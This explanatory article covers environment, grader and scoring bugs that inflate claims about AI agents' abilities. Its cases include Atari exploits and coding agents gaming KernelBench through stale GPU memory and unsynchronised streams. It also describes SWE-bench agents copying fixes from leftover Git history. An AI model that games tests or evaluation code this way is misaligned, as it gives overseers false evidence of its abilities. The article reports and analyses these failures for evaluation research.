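# Simulator and Scoring Bugs as a Source of Spurious Capability Claims

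## How an environment bug becomes a capability claim

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a neural network steering a simulated robot or a language model repairing code. Researchers learn what agents can do mostly by running them inside other software, called the environment, which takes an action and returns an observation and often a reward. An environment that imitates a physical or game world is a simulator. Like all software, environments contain implementation bugs, where the code does something its designers didn't intend. Some of these bugs change an agent's score. A spurious capability claim is a published statement about what an agent can do that relies on a score a bug helped produce.

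### From an action to a sentence in a paper

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. One run of the task, from reset to end, is an episode, and the total reward the agent collects in it is the return. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

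The randomness comes from a random number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a researcher can replay a run, or repeat an experiment with several seeds to see how much of the result was luck. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that different groups use to compare their agents.

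At each step of an evaluation, the agent sends an action and the environment computes its next state, using a random number generator for whatever the designers left to chance. The environment then returns an observation, and the loop repeats until the episode ends. A grader, meaning the code or model that decides whether the agent succeeded, turns the outcome into a score. The researchers average the scores of many episodes and report the average in a table. The table supports a claim such as "the agent finds its way through unfamiliar buildings 96% of the time", which is all that most readers see.

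Tests of language-model agents run in the same kind of loop. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which merges the records of 30 such benchmarks, defines an agent as a model plus a scaffold, the program that turns the model's text into actions, executes them and returns what happened. A task is an instruction together with a starting state, such as a code repository with a failing test. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and one or more checks examine it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the stored record of what the agent did and wrote, from the outcome, the state in which the agent left the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by announcing that it has booked the flight when the database contains no reservation, and a grader that reads only the transcript can pass it.

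### Four places where a bug can sit

The chain has four weak points: the dynamics, the randomness, the interface between the environment and the training code, and the grader.

The dynamics are the rules that take the environment from one state to the next. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, list typical errors: a mistyped constant, a term missing from hand-derived equations of motion, an integration method swapped for a faster one, and an observation vector assembled in the wrong order. They also found that in Reacher, a standard task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, the observation code reads a position before the simulator has updated it. Other flaws in the dynamics let agents move in physically impossible ways. In a hide-and-seek game that Dharna and colleagues describe, agents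 could push themselves along whether or not they touched the ground, and they learned to surf on top of boxes.

Random numbers determine details such as the layout of a maze or the agent's starting position. If the code gives every episode the same seed, a test of 100 episodes is one episode played 100 times, and an agent that has memorised a single route appears able to navigate. Seed leakage, in which the seeds, levels or starting states used for testing overlap with those used to train or tune the agent, has a similar effect. Bista (2026) lists such leakage among common evaluation failures in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, along with results from one seed that disappear under another. Bista also warns of teams of agents that coordinate only because the simulator always sets them up in a convenient order.

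The interface is easier to overlook, because in many projects nobody designs it. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) locates it where the environment's code exchanges data with the trainer, the program that gathers the agent's experience and adjusts its policy. Many faults here are silent, meaning they raise no error and the numbers stay in the expected range. In one mode of Gymnasium 1.3, a widely used library of environments, the logging code dropped the first reward of every episode except each environment's first episode. Gou and Lu also tested a cruder fault on Pendulum, a balancing task whose rewards are never above zero. They replaced every reward with zero before it reached the trainer, and the log then showed a return of 0, the best possible result, for policies that really scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

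Graders can fail by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play Minecraft and found a way to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The game did not count this as crafting, but the reward code did. When an answer must pass every check, adding checks makes it more likely that good work will be rejected. HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of legal work, uses this rule. *Messier* counts 60,187 checks across its 1,000 tasks, or about 60 per task. If each check wrongly rejected good work 1% of the time, independently of the rest, a flawless answer would pass only about 55% of the time (0.99 to the power 60).

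### A corridor with a forgotten flag

Suppose an agent has to reach a door at the end of a corridor. When it touches the door, the environment sets a "goal reached" flag to true, and the grader reads the flag at the end of the episode. The reset code should set the flag back to false, but someone left that line out. After the first success the flag stays true, so the grader counts every later episode as a success, whatever the agent does.

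If the agent's true success rate is p = 0.2, it fails on average (1 − p)/p = 0.8/0.2 = 4 times before its first success. The grader records no failures after that, so over 100 episodes the researchers report a success rate of about 96%. The expected number of recorded failures in N episodes is (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^N)/p, which at N = 100 differs from 4 by less than a billionth.

The size of the error depends on details that ought not to matter. Researchers often run several copies of an environment side by side, each with its own flag. Splitting the same 100 episodes over ten copies gives quite different numbers:

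| True success rate | Reported, one copy, 100 episodes | Reported, ten copies, 10 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 24% |
| 10% | 91% | 41% |
| 20% | 96% | 64% |
| 50% | 99% | 90% |

If one group tests an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on ten copies of the environment, and another tests an agent that succeeds 10% of the time on a single copy, the worse agent scores 91% and the better one 64%. The same bug can also lower scores. If the flag that isn't reset records a collision, and the grader fails every episode in which the flag is set, an agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time will have about four successes before its first crash and score about 4%.

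Repeating the test with new seeds would not reveal the bug, because the false score varies between runs about as much as a correct one would. Its standard deviation is about 4.5 points, compared with 4 for a correct test of the 20% agent over 100 episodes. The log contains no error messages or impossible values, but resetting the environment after a success and then reading the flag would expose the bug immediately.

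Bugs like the one in the corridor example also occur in real environments. Bista's list of common simulator bugs includes failing to empty queues and failing to reset packet counters between episodes. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history left by earlier trials.

Bugs can also lower scores, by as much as the grading rules that *Messier* treats as a design choice. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. A researcher at the company then found several faults, including a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the team fixed the faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, so the 53-point gain can't be attributed to the bug fixes alone. *Is Deep Reinforcement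 Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports bugs in older environments, such as score counters that rolled over and turned negative, and games of *BattleZone* that never ended, in which even 20 hours of random play earned no reward.

A bug that treats agents unequally can change their ranking. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found that in some tasks it had instructed agents to reach a stated score while its grader required a higher one. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction lost marks and did worse than models that ignored it.

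### Bugs, badly chosen rewards and leaked answers

A score can mislead even when all the code is correct. The usual example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that the company trained on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that points would reflect progress towards the finish. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and rammed other boats, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. The game worked as its makers intended, and the mistake was to infer racing skill from points.

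The same problem now occurs with coding agents. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the coding agent Codex, when asked to write a C compiler, instead produced a lookup table that passed 97% of the tests available to it and none of the held-out tests. The test code had no bugs, but the available tests covered too little of what a working compiler must do.

With contamination, the environment is sound and the goal is well chosen, but the agent's training data included the test answers, so recall is mistaken for skill. A bug requires a patch and a rerun, a badly chosen reward requires a new definition of success, and contamination requires new test items.

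*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) puts simulator bugs and bad rewards in one category because it treats the environment as part of the task specification. It describes the underlying problem with a simulator bug as "a failure of abstraction", a false assumption about the world that the designer never noticed making. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from flawed environments but call the boundary fuzzy. In one of their cases, agents in the game *StarCraft II* learned to leave the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in program then took over and fought well. Dharna and colleagues class this as an environment flaw because the designers fixed the environment, but write that they would have classed it as a reward flaw if the designers had added a penalty to the reward instead.

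Putting both cases under a single heading makes sense for someone who wants to build a safe agent, since the agent's behaviour is equally unwanted either way. The distinction is still useful to someone reading a results table. A workable test is whether the designers would call the responsible line of code a mistake if they saw it. If they would, the published number is wrong and someone can recompute it.

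That test leaves borderline cases. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes a training environment of phones on which a complete reset takes several minutes, so after each episode the environment only returns to the home screen. Files and clipboard contents can survive into the next episode, as they could if someone had forgotten the reset in the corridor example, but here the designers chose this behavior, documented it and defended it as practice for a messy world. They also run periodic full resets so that leftovers do not make tasks trivial. Other documented settings are simply unrealistic, such as the one in Habitat, an indoor-robot simulator, that lets an agent slide along a wall it has hit. *SoK* (2026), a review of RL for cybersecurity, includes a case study on database attacks in which one agent found 47.4% fewer vulnerabilities outside the simplified test environment. None of these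 is strictly a bug, but documenting them does little to support a claim that an agent can do a task in the real world, even if it protects a claim about the agent's score in the simulator.

### Why optimisation finds bugs

The corridor bug inflates a score even if the agent does nothing unusual. Other bugs raise the score only if the agent does something unusual, and behaviour that gains score through a bug instead of through the intended task is an exploit. Agents may find exploits even though the action sequences that trigger them are often bizarre. Bista describes an RL agent as "an optimizer over the simulator" and warns that it may discover a bug faster than a human does.

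If random exploration finds an exploit once in a million episodes, a tester who plays 100 episodes by hand has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it. A learner that runs ten million episodes will find it about ten times, and has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing it. One encounter can be enough for the learner to learn the exploit. The learning rule makes the actions that preceded a high return more likely, whether or not the designers intended that reward, so the next batch of episodes contains more of them and the policy comes to use the exploit more often.

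Stronger learners make this worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, leaving the poorer one closer to the intended task. The same environment code can therefore produce fair scores for one generation of agents and false scores for the next.

Language-model agents usually do not learn during a test, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates flaws that a model exploits during training from flaws that it exploits once deployed. An agent can still search for flaws within a single trial by reading files, running the tests and trying again, and it keeps whatever habits its training rewarded.

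Researchers also try many versions of an agent and publish the one that scores best, which favours any version that a bug happens to help. Low scores get more scrutiny than high ones. Anthropic advises developers to treat a 0% pass rate over many trials as a sign of a broken task, and a team whose agent fails has good reason to look for a bug. A team whose agent scores 96% has less reason to look, because it already has a result it can publish.

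## Case reports from games and physics simulators

Most well-documented environment bugs come from old video games and simulated physics, where a researcher can watch an agent and see that something is wrong. Many of the games ran on the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. Agents play them through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that imitates the console, passes the agent's joystick moves to the game and turns each change in score into a reward. A bug can be in the game itself, where human players could also use it, or in the surrounding software, where only agents encounter it. Bugs in the surrounding software can invalidate comparisons with human records set on the original console.

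### Q*bert

In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on it and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s. In each round, their program made 798 altered copies of a neural network by adding random noise to its 1.7 million parameters. Each copy played one episode. The program then averaged the 50 highest-scoring copies, giving more weight to the better ones, and started the next round from the result.

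Training on *Q\*bert* produced two strange ways of playing. In one, the agent stopped trying to finish the level and waited for an enemy to come close. It then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the kill earned enough points for an extra life, so it could keep repeating the cycle.

The other was a previously unreported bug. After completing the first level, the agent hopped around, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level as it should have. The platforms began to blink and the score climbed rapidly, reaching almost 1 million by the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that they did not know why.

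Three agents trained on *Q\*bert* were each tested in 30 games. The agent that had found the blinking-platform exploit averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137, and the best agent from a rival evolution strategy developed by OpenAI averaged 12,775. A standard deviation larger than the mean is a warning sign, and here it arose because the exploit failed in 22 of the 30 games. If those 22 games had earned nothing, the other eight would have averaged about 987,000 points. The published mean is therefore not typical of either the successful or the failed games, and a median would have hidden the exploit. The 30 games differed only in how long the agent sat idle at the start, so the exploit evidently depended on precise timing.

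The researchers listed the discovery of bugs among the paper's contributions, described the behaviour and posted a video. But the figure of 263,242 appears in their results table without a warning, and someone who copied that row would pass on a false record. The bug matters much less to the paper's main conclusion, that the old method keeps up with OpenAI's, because only three of the 24 pairs of agents compared played *Q\*bert*. Across all 24 comparisons, the old method won nine, lost seven and tied eight.

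*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a later collection of anecdotes, describes the enemy-baiting trick from the same experiment as a known bug in which the game fails to deduct a life. In the original paper, the agent loses a life and earns it back. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers. The trick is an implementation bug if the later account is right, but if the original is right, the game worked as designed and the trick is a case of badly chosen reward, like the circling boat in *CoastRunners*.

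### Montezuma's Revenge

In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player explores an underground temple, collecting keys and dodging skulls, and can go a long time without scoring. This made it a standard test of whether agents can explore. Over eight years, as agents got better at the game, researchers also found a series of problems with its software.

The earliest case involves a key in the first room that reappears after enough time has passed. Salimans and Chen documented this in 2018, when they trained an agent from a single recorded demonstration. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, consider it a feature of the game, because some levels can't be finished without taking that key more than once. Some of their best agents relied on it heavily, moving back and forth between the first room and the one next door until the key returned instead of travelling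 to distant rooms for keys. Over ten training runs the agents averaged 196,312 points, and the best run averaged 263,111. The scores are valid, but the highest ones partly reflect waiting for the key rather than exploring.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, found two faults that held scores down. Their method, Go-Explore, stores promising game states, returns to one of them and explores from there. One fault appeared when the method eventually took an agent past 1 million points, where the game's score counter rolls over. ALE computes the reward from the change in the score, so the rollover produced a reward of −1 million, heavily penalizing a learning algorithm for passing 1 million points.

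Ecoffet and colleagues patched the software. A version of Go-Explore that was also given the agent's room, position, keys and level then averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human record of 1.2 million. When they removed the usual limit of 400,000 frames per game, one agent frequently passed 40 million points, after the equivalent of about 58 hours of play. They could not have measured these scores without the patch. No earlier agent had come near 1 million points, so the fault had done no harm and nobody had had a reason to look for it.

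The other fault stopped an agent from entering the next level when it was on its last life, which doesn't happen in the original game. This badly hurt one version of Go-Explore, which had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return quickly to the entrance of a room, since losing a life carries no penalty. It often reached the end of a level with no lives to spare and got stuck. For this version only, Ecoffet and colleagues ended each episode at the first death.

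They argue that this avoids the bug without making the game easier. Comparison with other agents is still awkward, because *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* had already recommended against ending training episodes when the agent loses a life. Agents whose training episodes end that way get help in learning to avoid death that other agents don't.

Mhammedi and Cohan had to work around the most recent bug. It occurs in the middle room of each level, where a skull rolls along a platform beside a rope. If the agent jumps left from the rope and touches the platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room comes back, so the agent can fetch it and repeat the jump forever.

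This was especially damaging for their exploration method, which runs many copies of the game at once, makes random moves in each, and regularly restarts failed copies from the surviving copy with the most points. If a copy gets stuck at an endless source of points, failed copies will keep restarting from it, and the whole search stays on the same level.

Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector instead of changing the game's code. Whenever a copy gains points, the detector compares a 20-by-20-pixel patch of the screen with stored pictures of the middle room. It then checks the last four frames for a burst of movement near the rope. If both tests are positive, the detector treats the copy as dead, and a copy of the current leader replaces it.

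The detector operates during the exploration phase. The published scores come from agents produced in a later phase, which uses only the game's own rewards. Mhammedi and Cohan attribute the highest of these scores to waiting for the key. This explanation is plausible, but counting the faulty jumps in the test games would show whether the middle room also contributed.

### Endless games and overflowing counters

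Some faults surfaced only when researchers changed a routine setting. Earlier studies usually stopped each Atari game after 5 or 30 minutes. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* removed this limit, partly because strong agents were all reaching it with nearly the same score. Removing it exposed the endless games of *BattleZone* mentioned earlier, which occurred consistently, and similar ones that occurred occasionally in *Yar's Revenge*. A single endless game could derail an agent's training, so the researchers ended an episode whenever five minutes passed without any reward, however long the game had lasted. They had found the fault by chance and thought that other games probably had it too.

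The same team found that the score counter also overflowed in *Asterix*, *Video Pinball* and *Defender*. Their *Asterix* agent reached 1 million points, after which its score fluctuated between 0 and 1 million even though it was playing almost perfectly. They saw the same pattern in the published results of Rainbow and Ape-X, two of the leading methods of the time. Once agents are good enough to reach the rollover, their final scores are close to random, and a weaker agent can outscore a stronger one. The team advised researchers to ignore any reward below −1,000, since none of the 61 games they tested gives one legitimately.

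The problem may have affected other games too. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a patch only for *Montezuma's Revenge*, but they also list the best scores their search found in 55 games. In at least seven of these, including *Asterix*, *Video Pinball* and *BattleZone*, the best score is between 998,800 and 999,999. The games' scoring systems differ so much that this is unlikely to be a coincidence, and a penalty of 1 million points just above that range would explain it.

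*Q\*bert* is one of the seven. The search scored 999,975 points, compared with 26,172 for the best earlier agent. Ecoffet and colleagues don't explain how, but it may have used the blinking platforms. They write that the search beat human scores in all 55 games, but their main results don't depend on *Q\*bert* because it is not among the 11 games on which they trained and tested finished agents.

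Time limits also led to mistakes in published scores. In *Atlantis* a good agent never dies, and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. The paper that introduced PPO, a popular training method, reported 2,311,815 points on *Atlantis*. The team that had removed the time limit called this figure almost certainly wrong, because it seemed impossible to score so much in 30 minutes. According to the team, the paper on another method, C51, contained the same mistake, and an erratum was later published.

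### Simulated physics

Exploits of faulty physics are older than modern neural networks. In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the controller varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good controller stops the aircraft without putting too much stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot.

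Lehman and colleagues recount that Feldt expected to wait many generations for a solution, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt became suspicious, found nothing wrong with the evolutionary algorithm and turned to the simulator. The controllers were braking so violently that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. Zero force meant zero stress, so the worst possible landing received a perfect score.

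The story's heading calls the error a floating-point overflow, which is doubtful. In standard floating-point arithmetic, a number that is too large becomes infinity but does not wrap around as an integer would, so the program may have used integers at that point or converted the force to an integer. Feldt caught the error because the result came too easily.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks in a physics simulator. The simulator moved them forward in small time steps with Euler's method, which assumes that speed and force stay constant during each step. This works well for slow movements, but some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

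A weight on a spring shows where the extra energy comes from. If the weight has position x and velocity v, and oscillates at angular frequency ω, its acceleration is −ω²x. With a time step h, Euler's method computes:

- new position = x + hv
- new velocity = v − hω²x

The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Substituting the new values gives the old energy times 1 + (ωh)². The true energy is constant, so every step adds spurious energy. When ωh is 0.01, the gain is 0.01% per step, and the energy takes about 6,900 steps to double. A part that twitches ten times as fast gains 1% per step and doubles its energy in about 70 steps. Ordinary tests with slow movements would hardly show the error, but an algorithm that rewards speed favours the movements that make it large.

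A fault in the collision code also let the creatures throw themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. Sims fixed both problems, and the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

More recent learning agents have also exploited simulator flaws. The hide-and-seek game in the collection by Dharna and colleagues has movable boxes and ramps, and seekers can use a ramp to get over a wall. The hiders learned to push the ramps through the arena's walls, out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to surf on boxes using a different flaw, which let agents propel themselves without touching the ground. Both tricks helped in the game, but neither would work where walls are solid and pushing requires a foothold.

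A simulator fault can also make a task harder without anyone noticing at first. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot arm towards a target. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they saw that its main motor no longer worked. The arm was turning its elbow slowly away from the target and then quickly back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. Because it still reached the target, the success rate alone would not have revealed the fault.

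### How the stories were collected

Lehman and colleagues used mailing lists to ask digital evolution researchers for stories. They received 90 and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection, with the contributors as co-authors. Dharna and colleagues did something similar for machine learning as a whole. Of their 26 anecdotes, 16 are new accounts by the researchers involved. The other ten come from papers, interviews and other public statements, and in some cases Dharna and colleagues contacted the people concerned to clarify details. They mostly left out demonstrations staged to provoke bad behaviour.

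These checks make it likely that the events took place, though neither procedure required anyone to rerun the old code. The conflicting accounts of *Q\*bert* show that details can change even when the original researchers help retell the story. One well-recorded case is enough to establish that a mechanism exists. The blinking platforms are such a case, since Chrabaszcz and colleagues published their code and a video along with the scores.

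The collections are much weaker evidence about how often bugs inflate published claims. Among the cases here, *Q\*bert* is the clearest example of an exploit that raised a number in a results table, and the researchers disclosed it in the same paper. Feldt and Sims found their bugs while developing their systems. Ecoffet and colleagues and Mhammedi and Cohan reported their own workarounds. Outsiders pointed out the erratic *Asterix* scores and the doubtful *Atlantis* record. These cases make researchers look very honest, but people can only send in stories about bugs they know of, so someone who unknowingly published an inflated score would have nothing to submit.

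The stories are also biased towards large, visible effects. The 32 were chosen from 90 because they were good stories, and nobody counted the experiments in which no bug appeared or no one noticed one. The *Q\*bert* exploit was hard to miss because it raised the best known score about fortyfold, from around 24,000 to nearly 1 million. In the same experiment, variation between agents would have concealed a bug that added 20% to every score. The two agents that had not found the blinking platforms came from the same algorithm with the same settings, and one scored more than three times as much as the other.

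## Case reports from coding and security agents

Researchers could watch the *Q\*bert* agent exploit a bug on video, but a language-model agent leaves code and a transcript instead. In 2025 and 2026, several developers published their agents' code or transcripts along with their scores. Outsiders reran the code or read the transcripts, and some of the scores were revised down.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

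A kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the computing for neural networks. PyTorch, a software library, supplies ready-made kernels, but a skilled engineer can often write a faster one in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. KernelBench tests whether AI can do this too. Each of its 250 tasks is a piece of PyTorch code, and the agent must write a program that produces the same output in less time. The grader checks the output and measures the running time. A speedup of 2x means the new program takes half as long.

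On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented an agent that writes CUDA kernels. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported that it matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speedup was 1.52x on those 186 tasks and 1.34x on all 250, but they reported speedups of 50x or more for a few operations. The larger numbers got the attention, as in the trade report headline *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

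To improve its kernels, the agent had several language models propose candidates, and the evaluation code rejected any with the wrong output. The agent then showed the models up to five kernels that had passed, sorted from slowest to fastest, and asked for better ones. A kernel that does no work but passes the output check will be the fastest on that list, so the agent will show it to the models as the best example.

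A reader with the username main_horse tested the published kernels and found that the agent had cheated. Sakana AI confirmed this on X within two days of the launch. *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), a page of collected notes, reproduces the statement in full. The agent had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, and it had also exploited flaws in the tasks. The company apologised, said it had strengthened the evaluation code, and promised a revised paper.

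The statement doesn't explain the memory exploit, but *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a similar one. The evaluation code first runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory. If the kernel being tested then gets the same memory for its output and writes nothing there, the grader reads the old answer and marks the kernel correct.

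The company's chief executive, David Ha, soon gave a much lower estimate. He told Nikkei Asia that he expected the real gain to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1x to 2x, according to Techmeme's summary of the interview, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September. They ran a newer version of the agent on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13x. When they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49x. Some of the kernels that exploited such flaws had shown speedups of 50x to 120x.

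The September figure of 1.49x is not a correction of February's 1.52x, because it is an average from a different run with different language models, while the February figure is a median that leaves out the tasks on which the agent failed to match PyTorch. Three fake speedups of 120x among 200 tasks would raise an arithmetic mean from 1.49x to about 3.3x but barely move the median. The February median may therefore have been roughly right even though some of the very large speedups were false.

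The drop to 1.49x also reflects both bugs and badly designed tasks. METR had already found problems in about 40 KernelBench tasks, including needlessly slow PyTorch code, outputs so small that rounding errors could swamp them, and outputs that hardly changed with the input. On tasks of the last kind, a kernel can return a constant and pass even though the grader works as intended.

Sakana AI's web page of the same title now shows the new abstract instead of the old announcement. The abstract criticises "existing kernel generation benchmarks" without mentioning the company's earlier claim. The February kernels are still in use, so other researchers have to check them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own agents with Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels on 59 tasks. For each task, the researchers started with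 the fastest supposedly correct kernel and worked down the list until they found one that wasn't gaming the test.

### CUDA-L1 and the second queue

Five months after Sakana AI's apology, the DeepReinforce team published KernelBench results that were inflated by a different fault. The team had used reinforcement learning to train a language model, CUDA-L1, with speedup as the reward. The original abstract, still on the paper's Hugging Face page, claims an average speedup of 17.7x and a peak of 449x.

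A GPU takes its work from queues called streams and can process several at once. KernelBench started and stopped its timer on the main stream. The trained model learned to write programs that put their work on extra streams, so the main stream was free almost immediately and the timer stopped while the GPU was still computing. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the DeepReinforce team's own account, reports that 82 of the 250 programs did this and produced an overall speedup of 18x that was "entirely fake". The team changed the code to wait for every stream before stopping the timer. The paper now reports an average speedup of 3.12x, a median of 1.42x and a peak of 120x.

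It isn't clear who found the fault first. DeepReinforce writes that it identified the exploit during initial training, yet the paper's first abstract gave almost exactly the speedup the team now calls fake. On the Hugging Face page, an outside tester complained of missing synchronisation between streams, among other errors. The tester had tested five randomly chosen tasks and found speedups below 1.5x after correcting the measurements and removing optimisations that PyTorch already offers. The team replied that it had fixed the synchronisation. It corrected the paper by uploading new versions, and the current abstract omits the old figures.

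Some of the remaining large speedups are real but are weak evidence of skill in writing kernels. In one task, the baseline PyTorch code inefficiently builds a full diagonal matrix, nearly all zeros, and multiplies it by another matrix. CUDA-L1 instead multiplied each row of the other matrix by a single number, which was 64 times as fast.

The 120x peak is harder to defend. The program behind it checks whether one of the task's settings is zero and, if so, skips the computation. The task caps every value at that setting and then raises any lower value to it, so the answer is always zero when the setting is zero. Dropping this result would reduce the corrected average from 3.12x to about 2.65x.

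### Later commits in SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software. An agent receives a description of a bug and the project's code from before the repair, and the grader runs tests on the agent's version. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks that human reviewers judged solvable.

Software projects usually keep their history in Git, a program that stores each set of changes as a "commit". The benchmark used copies of each project rolled back to its state before the repair, but these copies still contained later commits, including the repair itself. An agent could list them with an ordinary Git command and copy the repair.

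Users reported the fault on the project's public issue tracker in 2025. The maintainers replied that they already had code to remove the later history and had believed it worked. Based on a quick search, they thought that only recent models had exploited the fault, and only in a small fraction of tasks. They then released new copies without the later commits and did further clean-up in early 2026.

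The fault affected evaluators differently. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own logs and found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had looked at later commits in some tasks but never at the actual fix. CAISI also found that someone had accidentally left a solution in a configuration file in its copy of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a safer procedure, in which the research group deletes all history after the date of the bug report and blocks network access.

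The clearest revision came in January 2026, when IQuestLab lowered the SWE-bench Verified score of its open coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, from 81.4% to 76.2%, a drop equivalent to 26 tasks. The original score had put the model ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77.2%) and GPT-5.1 (76.3%), and the corrected score put it behind both. Outside readers of the lab's published transcripts had seen the model looking up future commits. According to aicybr's review, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the lab had used outdated copies of the tasks. It then reran the test with the official copies and published the corrected score.

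Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also had old copies, and in 2026 it measured their combined effect with open internet access. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a stricter setup that replaces the project's history with a single commit and blocks the internet, except for approved sources of software packages. Under this setup, Claude Opus 4.8 at its "max" effort setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of this kind, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

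The history fault accounts for only part of these drops. Jain's audit of the Opus 4.8 transcripts found that the model looked up the fix online in 57% of runs and searched the Git history for it in 9%. The stricter setup also removes legitimate help, such as online documentation and the project's earlier history. This seems to have mattered little, at least for the older Opus 4.6, whose score changed by less than a point. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to look up the answer.

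Closing both routes also changed the rankings. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. Four of them show how unevenly the scores fell:

| Model and setting | Standard score (rank) | Stricter score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% (1) | 82.0% (1) |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% (9) | 71.6% (18) |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% (10) | 75.2% (11) |
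| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% (15) | 76.1% (8) |

Cursor prefers its private benchmark, so it has an interest in showing that public ones are unreliable. But its own model dropped to last place, which makes the result more credible.

Another leak in SWE-bench Multilingual came from the installed software, though nobody had put the answer itself in the environment. One task concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data, but the test machine had a newer version of jq without the bug. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, failed, inferred that someone had already fixed it, and went looking for the fix.

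### A mistake in METR's curve fit

In March 2026 METR corrected a fault that came after grading, in the code that turns passes and failures into a headline number. METR's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. For a task of length t, METR models the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

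where h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The code is supposed to choose the h and β that best fit the results. It also subtracted a penalty of β² from the measure of fit, so it favoured curves that were too shallow.

A strong model passes most of the available tasks, so its success rate falls to 50% only near the end of the data. A shallower curve reaches that point later, which gives a longer horizon. For weak models the penalty tended to shorten the horizon, so the mistake made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

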